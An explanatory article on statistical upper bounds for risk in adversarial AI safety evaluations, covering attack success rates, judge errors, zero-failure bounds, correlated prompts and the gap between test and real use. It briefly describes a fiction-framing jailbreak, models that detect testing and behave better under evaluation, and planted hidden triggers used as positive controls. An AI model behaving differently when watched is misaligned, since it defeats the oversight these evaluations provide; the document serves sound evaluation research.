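# Upper bounds on risk in adversarial AI safety evaluations: measurement error, overfitting and conservative estimates

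## Estimated risk, true risk and the direction of an error

An adversarial safety evaluation, often called red-teaming, measures how often people or programs can make an AI system do something harmful by attacking it. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model. Red teams at first mostly collected examples of failures, but increasingly they also report how often attacks succeed. Companies and regulators rely on that rate when they decide whether a system is fit for release.

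Such a decision depends on the true risk, which is the rate at which the system would cause a defined harm under the real use and real attacks that a claim covers. An evaluation reports only an estimate of that rate, the estimated risk. The two differ for many reasons, and the direction of the difference matters as much as its size, because an estimate that is too low can lead to a dangerous system being released to the public.

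### From a harmful goal to a success rate

Suppose a company plans to release a chat assistant and wants to know how often it would help a scammer write a fraudulent message. The testers begin with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what aims, access and resources they have. In this case, the attacker is an amateur with an ordinary account and one evening to try. The testers then write down 200 harmful goals, such as an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks for the reader's password. The assistant refuses most of these requests when they are made directly, so the testers wrap each one in an attack, here a story about a novelist who needs the text for a chapter. A judge then decides whether each response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword search, or another language model. Here it marks 8 of the 200 responses as harmful, so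 the attack success rate is 4%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals achieved, not attacks that worked. The same assistant would get a higher rate if the testers tried every goal 50 times and counted it as achieved whenever any attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is therefore the share of harmful goals for which the judge found a success within a stated number of attempts, and it means little without that number.

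Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the judge from the true criterion of harm, which could be a careful expert's verdict under the company's written policy. The claim is about harm under that criterion, but the test has only the judge's labels. The estimated risk falls when the judge marks a harmful response as safe (a false negative, or missed harm) and rises when it marks a harmless response as harmful (a false positive, or false alarm).

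The assistant's replies also vary by chance, because a language model normally draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal now and the fraudulent email an hour later. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour when the model is sampled. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set out to bound this probability in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, since nobody can compute it directly because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if the testers send it once, but if users send it a million times, they will get about a hundred fraudulent emails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes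 the same point, that harmful outputs too rare to notice in a test can still occur at the scale of deployment.

### What an upper bound has to do

The 4% is a best guess, and nothing in it shows on which side of the truth it lies. A cautious decision needs a different kind of number, a value U computed from the test results such that

Pr(true risk ≤ U) ≥ 95%.

U is a one-sided bound, so it fails only if the true risk is above U. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same definition with a general confidence level, 1 − δ, in place of 95%. For 8 successes in 200 independent tests, the standard calculation gives a U of about 7.1%.

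As the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, the 95% is how often the calculation would be right over very many studies, provided that every assumption behind it holds. It is not the probability that the true risk is below 7.1%, because once the testers have computed that number, the true risk is either below it or not. The assumptions matter a great deal in safety testing. A conservative bound is therefore an estimate built so that the true risk exceeds it only with a small, stated probability, given stated assumptions.

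An upper bound on risk must be tight, meaning as low as the evidence allows, as well as valid. A bound of U = 100% is valid for every system and requires no testing, but it is useless for distinguishing a safe assistant from an unsafe one.

Setting an upper bound well above the true risk has drawbacks. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, note that an overly strict evaluation can lead to needless limits on a model and erode the trust that evaluations will need when a real danger appears. In the example, a company that believes the risk to be 60% might stop its assistant from discussing bank emails at all, turning away customers who want to know whether a message is genuine. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the same tension in policy, where acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and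 waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. How large a margin is justified depends on the harm. A large margin is easier to defend for help with a biological weapon than for a scam email that the swindler could have written unaided.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

True risk can be an average or a maximum. Let h(x, a) be the elicitation probability of the prompt produced by applying attack a to request x. Average risk is the mean of h(x, a) over the requests and attacks that occur in real use. Let r(a) be the mean of h(x, a) over requests for one attack a, and let A be the set of attacks the threat model allows. Worst-case risk is the maximum of r(a) over A, which is the value of r(a) for the most effective attack.

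The average risk can be far below the maximum. Most people who ask the assistant for a scam email will ask clumsily and fail, so the average might be 1% even though some carefully built prompt works on nine goals out of ten. The average then rises towards the maximum once somebody posts that prompt online. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, observing that a model with low expected risk may still perform arbitrarily badly on any given input.

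Average risk is open to ordinary statistics. If the testers can draw requests and attacks at random from real use, a large enough sample gives a bound. Worst-case risk is not open to them in this way, for a reason that fits on one line. The testers try some finite list of attacks T, every one of which belongs to A, and so

max { r(a) : a in T } ≤ max { r(a) : a in A }.

A maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole of it. The best attack found thus gives a lower bound on worst-case risk and never an upper one. More data does not help, since a million repetitions of the novelist story would measure r for the novelist story very precisely and leave every untried attack exactly where it was. Trying everything is out of the question too. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, remark that there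 are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. (There is one wrinkle. The testers only estimate each r(a), and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to come out too high, so on a small test set luck can mask part of the shortfall.)

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack. An obscure model has many weaknesses that the attack fails to find, so its measured risk looks like that of a robust model.

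A search for attacks cannot by itself give an upper bound on the worst case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) limits its claim to novices and requires a red team that is competitively resourced, properly motivated and, on average, more competent than those novices. If the red team meets these requirements, its results err on the high side. Che and colleagues borrow a rule from safety engineering, which is to test a structure under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet. They let testers alter the model's internal workings, which someone typing into a chat window cannot do. The success rate of such an attack is an upper bound on the worst case if no attack available to the real adversary does better. Both arguments depend on assumptions about people and attacks that no sample size can settle.

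### Six places where a score goes wrong

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. This can happen at six steps between a result of "8 out of 200" and a claim about fraud after release.

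| Step | What makes the system look safer than it is | Can statistics alone bound the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A lucky draw, or a list short of the goals that succeed | The luck, yes, for independent draws from the right population; a skewed list, no |
| Judging | Missed harms | Only with a sample of responses that trusted people have labelled |
| Number of attempts | Fewer tries per goal than real attackers make | Yes for repeats of the same prompts, but often too loosely to be useful |
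| Strength of attack | Attacks weaker than the threat model allows | No |
| Reuse of test items | A system, or a choice of system, fitted to the items | Not from the old items; fresh ones are necessary |
| Test against real use | Better behaviour under test, or easier conditions | No |

The 200 goals stand in for every scam request that the assistant will ever receive. In its *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. A confidence bound can extend a result from the listed items to that population, but *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires for its own version of the bound that the trials be independent and drawn from the conditions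 of actual operation.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. If the 200 prompts are 20 ideas in ten wordings each, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the effective sample size (the number of independent tests that would carry as much information) is 20. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. Treating related tests as independent makes U too low, even if it leaves the 4% unchanged.

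Errors in judging are a different problem. Suppose experts reread all 200 responses and find 12 harmful ones. The judge had caught 7 of these, missed 5, and flagged one harmless response, so the score was 4% when it should have been 6%. The 7.1% bound applies to how often this judge would flag a response, not to how often the assistant does harm. Testing 20,000 goals with the same judge would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's flagging rate.

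A prompt with elicitation probability p succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 63% for p = 1% and K = 100. But an average of 1% across prompts can also arise because one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In that case, trying a prompt a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. For a given average, the risk from repeated tries is highest when every prompt has the same probability, so substituting the upper bound U for p gives a valid bound however the probabilities are distributed. This bound is rarely tight. With U at 7.1%, it already exceeds 97% at fifty tries.

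A test with weak attacks gives only a lower bound on risk, because stronger attacks may succeed where those failed. A static test set is a fixed list of prompts or attacks written without regard to the system under test, and a developer may have patched the system against exactly those attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular system or defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks. Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

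A positive control gives some protection here. This is a system known to have the weakness or capability in question, which testers use to check that their test can detect it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models that researchers build with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour to see whether safety measures detect it. If a test misses the planted flaw, its clean results can't be trusted. Finding the flaw shows only that the test can detect that one, and others may be harder to find.

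Overfitting to a test set means scoring better on known test items than on new items of the same kind, because the known items influenced the system or the choice of system. When the score measures refusals, overfitting makes the assistant look safer than it is. In tests of dangerous skills, it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that solves a hacking task from memory because the task was in its training data, so the result overstates the model's ability to discover anything new. The usual remedy is a held-out test set, which testers keep from developers so that nobody can fit a system to it. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out an official programme of this kind, with hidden data in a sealed-off testing environment.

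The last step is the hardest to quantify. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes results less trustworthy. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this concern, in which a capable system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so behavioural tests give only a lower bound on ability unless the system cooperates. Clymer and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment.

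Real use can also be safer than the test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could act on it or could have managed with a web search. Twelve scam emails do not necessarily lead to twelve frauds, and a live service may ban the account after the third attempt. Evaluators have no basis for assuming that these overestimates roughly cancel the underestimates from missed harms and untried attacks unless they have measured both.

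## What a test without failures proves: results from probability theory

Suppose the scam-email assistant improves and now refuses every request in a test. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes and the requests are independent draws from real use, so chance is the only remaining source of error. The estimated risk is 0%, but the true risk may be higher. An assistant that fails on average once in a thousand requests will usually get through a few hundred without failing.

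### The bound for zero failures

If the true risk is p, a single test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound U is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true risk is higher than U, the testers will see at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so they will wrongly report this bound less than 5% of the time.

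The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small, so U is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were then claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

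Kaur applies the exact formula to the sizes of two public test sets. AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, has 520 items, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. The version of SafetyBench that Kaur examines has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701. At a rate of 0.57%, a million requests would produce about 5,700 failures. This number is also an upper bound, and forecasting the actual number would require further assumptions about how risk varies between prompts.

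When the test does produce failures, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k failures in n tests, U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. One failure in 520 raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. The 7.1% bound for 8 successes in 200 came from this equation too. Many publications give a two-sided interval instead, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit and so puts 0.025 on the right-hand side. The upper limit for 0 in 520 is then 0.71%, so a reader comparing two published bounds needs to know which kind each one is.

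Because failures come in whole numbers, the method cannot achieve exactly 95% confidence and errs on the side of caution. The US National Center for Health Statistics describes it as generally conservative, meaning that the interval contains the true proportion more often than the stated confidence level.

Nazeri and colleagues used the two-sided version on a single prompt, which they sent to a model many times. They saw no harmful replies at a low temperature (a setting that makes replies less random) and four at a higher one, where the bounds jumped as these replies appeared. A bound for one setting therefore doesn't apply to another. Because the bounds can jump, testers should also fix n in advance. If they watch the bound and stop when it looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

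### How far a clean result should shift belief

The bound marks off the rates that a clean run makes implausible. Kaur asks a different question, which is how far the run should move somebody who is undecided between two particular rates. One is an elevated rate p₁ and the other an acceptable rate p₀ = r·p₁, where Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, a halving of the risk. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

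Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. For 520 clean tests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts the odds almost fourteenfold.

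A run without failures is surprising only if failures were expected. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 tests would produce about five failures on average, but at 0.1% they would often produce none.

Let τ be the largest ratio that a decision-maker would accept as sufficient evidence. Solving Λ₀ ≤ τ for the number of tests gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / [p₁(1 − r)].

Suppose that at most N tests are feasible. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a run without failures can still reach the threshold, which is about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. If N is 100,000 and the threshold requires only that the odds halve, this rate is 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no fixed list of feasible size provides even that much evidence of safety. Kaur argues that if a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this rate, developers should stop enlarging the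 test set and look for another kind of evidence, but does not claim that any danger does.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run containing exactly one failure, whose likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r)·[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − 1).

A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which for 520 tests is 0.133%, or one in 750. For rarer harms, the failure is stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it provides 266 times as much evidence as the clean run, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because a clean run is almost certain under both hypotheses while a failure is twice as likely under one as under the other.

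Above a rate of one in 750, the clean run becomes the stronger evidence, and Kaur emphasises that at a 1% rate it carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because one failure in 520 is far fewer than a 1% rate predicts and so also favours the safer hypothesis. Kaur's formula implies that the two results point in opposite directions only below 0.27%, so the clean run outweighs contrary evidence only between 0.13% and 0.27%. A failure that testers can reproduce also settles whether the system can produce the harmful output, which no clean run can do.

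### How many tests each claim needs

Kaur turns these formulas into a ladder of claims, all with r = 0.5.

| What a clean run should establish | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upper bound at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds on the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
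| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row is easy to meet, since ten tests without a failure already give an upper bound of 26%. The third row is the zero-failure equation solved for n instead of U.

Kaur then compares eight published test suites with the ladder. The largest has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the 1% column, but only for the first two rows of the 0.1% column and the first row of the columns after it. A system that fails on one in a thousand requests would complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and the 313-item StrongREJECT suite 73% of the time.

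Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of tests for each suite to see how often a standard significance test would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It detected the fall 18.7% of the time with the 400 items of HarmBench, 22.6% with AdvBench, and 59.3% with the 2,100 items of SafetyBench. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. By the same arithmetic, a new version that doubles the risk from 0.5% to 1% would often go undetected.

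Kaur audited little besides the size of the suites. The audit assumes the same harm rates for all eight, although the suites measure different things. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the 250 prompts that Kaur counts for XSTest are harmless ones that check for needless refusals. A perfect score on either would not bound how often a model writes scam emails. The 0.14% above is therefore the bound that 2,100 tests of the right kind could prove.

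### Related prompts count for less

All of these numbers assume independent tests, but test authors often write many wordings of the same few ideas. If the outcomes within a family of m related prompts have a correlation of ρ, each prompt adds its own variance to the total and a further share ρ for each of its m − 1 siblings. This multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect,

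1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur's example has families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 prompts of AdvBench would be worth 153. With 153 in place of 520, the zero-failure bound rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

Official statisticians routinely make this substitution. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) prescribes a Clopper-Pearson interval that uses the effective sample size for complex surveys. Kaur advises against the substitution because the design effect describes a variance, while the Clopper-Pearson equation requires a count of independent trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. For 21 families of 25 and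 the same correlation, a run without failures gives a bound of about 1.2% under that model. Both methods raise the bound, but by noticeably different amounts.

A run without failures contains no information about ρ, because evaluators can't see whether failures cluster if there are none. Parker and colleagues meet the same problem in health surveys, where an estimate of zero has an estimated variance of zero and the effective sample size is undefined. They fall back on the nominal sample size and flag the result for a statistician to review. In a safety evaluation, using the nominal sample size errs toward understating the risk, because it gives the lowest of the bounds just mentioned. Evaluators have to take ρ from earlier runs that had failures, or assume a high value.

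A cautious method that needs no value for ρ is to count each family as a single trial. A family is clean only if every member is, so a family with an average failure rate of p is clean with probability at most 1 − p. For 21 clean families of equal size, the bound is 13% whatever the correlation within them, provided the families are independent of each other. This bound is more than twenty times as high as the naive one.

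Measurements suggest that dependence between prompts is common. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted prompts from several well-known test sets into numerical representations of their meaning and checked whether these formed clusters. On a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and values near 1 mean strong clustering, every set or category they examined scored above 0.6, including three parts of HarmBench. They then ran four sets of attacks on two small language models and found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the highest factor applied to AdvBench, its 520 prompts would count as 93 independent samples, and a test without failures would give an upper bound of 3.2%.

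The correction can also change the estimate itself. For one set of attacks, it lowered the average success rate on one model from 31% to about 26% and raised it on the other from 21% to 24%. The corrected intervals describe only the average over the clusters already in the test, where the researchers sampled each prompt 25 times. They leave out the uncertainty about topics outside the test, so they are not upper bounds on risk in general.

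*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how doubts about independence affect confidence in software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars. In its first example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each clean test raises confidence that the software meets this target. If the assessor allows any chance that failures and successes cluster, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the software keeps passing.

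Confidence can decline as a run without failures grows longer because even good software eventually fails. Software that fails once in 100,000 uses is very unlikely to pass a million tests in a row, so a run of that length starts to suggest that the tests all pass for some shared reason. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy and checks that overlook failures. A language model that recognizes a test and behaves well throughout would have the same effect, and Kaur notes that the total evidence is then limited by that single decision, however many prompts follow. Confidence does not decline in this way if the software might be free of faults, but Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software built on machine learning to be fault-free, and there is little reason to expect it of a chat assistant.

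### Why a campaign is one trial

A skilled attacker might send the assistant a hundred messages in an evening, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole evening as one trial because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial needs a different expert, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and must carry nothing over from the first.

If five experts each send a hundred messages and none gets through, treating the messages as 500 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6%. Treating the campaigns as five trials gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The 45% figure is an upper bound on the chance that a sixth campaign of the same kind would succeed, which is useful to a buyer or a regulator in a way that the 0.6% figure is not.

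A campaign that finds no harm can still be strong evidence, because an expert may be far better than a list of prompts at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds harm if the risk is elevated, and q₀ the probability if the risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of n campaigns that find no harm is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one such campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts from a list at a harm rate of 0.1%.

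Both probabilities matter. A campaign whose judge accepts any vaguely persuasive email as a scam will succeed against nearly every assistant, so its rare failures reveal very little. If q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, a failure reveals nothing. If q₀ is 85% instead, five failed campaigns together carry slightly less evidence than the single one above. (The figures give a gap between the two kinds of campaign of about a factor of five per campaign, not the two orders of magnitude stated in Kaur's caption.) An attack success rate can't show this, because it is a single number and the comparison needs both q₁ and q₀.

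Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real values are hard to obtain. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, and the estimate will be too high if the system under test hides its behaviour better than the control. Estimating q₀ requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Where the values are uncertain, the evaluator can avoid overstating the evidence by using a low figure for q₁ and a high one for q₀.

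### Whose harm rates, and whose threshold?

Kaur takes the harm rates from published estimates, which are sparse, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". Kaur writes of testing a category with a base rate of 1%, but a company that already knew the rate would not need the test. The calculation makes better sense if p₁ is the rate the company wants to rule out, which it chooses rather than measures. The acceptable rate then needs just as much scrutiny. A clean run of AdvBench provides an almost fourteenfold shift from 1% towards 0.5%, but a system at 0.5% still produces 5,000 harmful replies per million requests.

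The threshold τ depends on values and prior beliefs. Kaur derives it from the rule that a company should release a model only if the expected cost of releasing an unsafe one is no greater than the expected cost of delaying a safe one. This gives

τ = 1/(L·O),

where L is the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O is the prior odds that the risk is elevated. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs the odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean tests at a rate of 1%. Raising L to 10,000 only doubles that number, because the cost enters through a logarithm. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. Disputes about how bad a disaster would be therefore matter less to the size of the test than disputes about which rate to rule out.

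Prior odds are easier to abuse. If L is 100, a developer who starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of its own model gets a threshold of 1 and needs no test. The upper confidence bound avoids this problem because it uses no prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can affect a risk estimate when no failures have been observed. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction, while the old agent harmed 15 in every 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The priors that statisticians commonly call neutral give anything from about 1.8% to almost zero, and one centred on the old agent's record gives 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state what they know and report the whole range of uncertainty. That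 is reasonable advice for a drug much like its predecessor, but it is harder to follow for a new AI model, because the test is partly meant to establish how closely the model resembles the last one.

A compromise is to let assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out this worst case for software that must run without failures. They stress that such conservatism is relative, because the prior that gives the most pessimistic result for one claim may not do so for another.

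Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The upper bound made the disorder look less likely, so a conservative bound on one quantity does not necessarily give a conservative estimate of another calculated from it.

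### From the test to real use

A much larger gap remains even if the tests are independent and everyone agrees on the threshold. The bound applies to Q, the distribution from which the testers drew their requests, and may not hold for P, the distribution of requests in real use. Kaur gives a counterexample in which a system does harm on every request in some region A and on no others. A is very rare under Q but makes up nearly all of P, so the risk is close to 0 under Q and close to 1 under P.

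Suppose a model fails on every request in a set A and on no others. Let A be the requests in a language that the testers hardly used, which make up 1 in 10,000 draws from the test distribution Q but 99% of real traffic. A test of 520 requests from Q will miss A about 95% of the time, and the testers will then report an upper bound of 0.57%. That bound is correct for Q, where the risk is 0.01%, but the risk in real traffic is 99%. Testing more requests from Q would only lower the bound.

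To get from Q to P, evaluators need an assumption that links them, such as that no kind of request is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. The true risk is then at most w times the risk under Q. If w is 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%, and if w is 174 or more, the bound is useless. Traditional reliability testing addresses the difference between Q and P at the start. Salako and Zhao require testers to generate each case with the same probability that it has in operation. This is feasible for a reactor's protection system but much less feasible for software that accepts any text from anyone.

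Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had sent to chatbots, which gives some evidence of how much the two distributions differ. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. The test sets therefore do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. Kaur acknowledges that it is still unknown whether they resemble real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of such requests seems to exist.

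### What developers disclose

Readers can compute these bounds only if developers publish the counts. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models found just one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine documents gave the information about related prompts needed to interpret such a rate.

The one exception, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), shows how much can depend on the unit of counting. The company tested 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. On that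 reading, the published rate of 4 in 328 is, if anything, too high for someone who sends a prompt once, and about right for someone who sends it five times.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, which developers would fill in for each type of harm. The first group describes the test: the threat model, the method of attack, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and how many responses the testers sampled per prompt. The next covers the statistics, including the correlation between related prompts, an upper bound with and without a correction for that correlation, and the smallest change the test could have detected. Developers would also state their threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it, and the detection rates q₁ and q₀. Finally, they would report how the test prompts compare with real use, and whether the results hold under rewording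 and new kinds of attack.

Most of these entries only require writing down, but q₀ and the comparison with real use would take new research. The template divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt. This is right if n counts responses. A developer who enters 328 prompts as n and five responses per prompt as m would correct twice for the correlation between responses to the same prompt, making the test look weaker than it was.

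The last entry covers whether the harm might be too rare for any feasible test to detect. If so, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean results cannot certify the system against this harm, and to name the other evidence it bases its decision to release the system on.

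## Bounding risk when the judge makes mistakes: statistical methods

The bounds in the last section assumed a judge that never errs. To convert a faulty judge's flag rate into the rate of harm, evaluators need to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

Let α be the true risk and q the rate at which the judge flags responses. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Every flag is either a caught harm or a false alarm, so

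q = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

In the scam-email example, the judge caught 7 of the 12 harmful responses and flagged 1 of the 188 harmless ones, so its TPR is 58% and its FPR is 0.5%. The equation then reproduces the misleading score: 0.583 × 0.06 + 0.0053 × 0.94 = 0.04.

Whether the raw score is too high or too low depends on the true risk, α, as well as on the judge. A result in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) implies that the score overstates the risk when α is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it when α is above. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the crossover is at 33%, so it makes nearly every reasonably safe system look worse than it is. The judge in the scam example seldom raises a false alarm but misses a lot, and its crossover is at 1.3%. Judges of that kind are more dangerous because they make any system with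 a true risk above that low crossover look safer than it is.

### A bound that ignores false alarms

Solving the equation for the true risk gives

α = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's behaviour in large samples, assuming that TPR and FPR differ. If they were equal, the judge would flag harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its flags would give no information about which responses were harmful.

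An evaluator who wants a conservative bound can leave FPR unmeasured. The same formula can be written as

α = 1 − (TPR − q)/(TPR − FPR).

If q is below TPR, a larger FPR shrinks the denominator, which makes the fraction larger and α smaller. The largest possible α is therefore q/TPR, reached when FPR is zero. This value rises as q rises or TPR falls, so a cautious estimate uses a high value for q and a low one for TPR.

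Suppose a judge flags 20 of 2,000 independent responses and, in a separate check, catches 80 of 100 responses that experts know to be harmful. With one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bounds, q is at most 1.45% and TPR is at least 0.72. Dividing the bound on q by the bound on TPR gives an upper bound on the true risk of about 2.0%, twice the raw score. Each bound fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time. For 95% joint confidence, the evaluator can use two 97.5% bounds, which raises the result to about 2.2%.

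The lower bound on a judge's TPR depends heavily on the number of known harmful responses used to test it. A judge that catches ten out of ten has a lower bound of 0.74, barely above the 0.72 for the judge that caught 80 out of 100. Runs without any flags also need the correction. With a TPR of at least 0.72, the 0.57% bound for 520 tests without a flag becomes 0.8%.

Setting FPR to zero can make the bound needlessly loose. If the judge's FPR were 1%, a harmless system would still produce about 20 flags in 2,000. That is few enough for experts to read them all. If they confirm 12, the upper bound on the rate of confirmed harms is 0.97%. This rate is exactly TPR·α, so dividing its bound by 0.72 gives an upper bound of about 1.3% on the true risk.

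### Testing against a fixed limit

Reading every flagged response takes a lot of work when there are thousands. A judge with an FPR of 5% would flag about 500 of 10,000 responses even from a harmless system. If evaluators assume the FPR is zero, they can never show that such a system's risk is below 5%. They have to estimate the FPR instead and subtract the false alarms, while allowing for error in the estimate.

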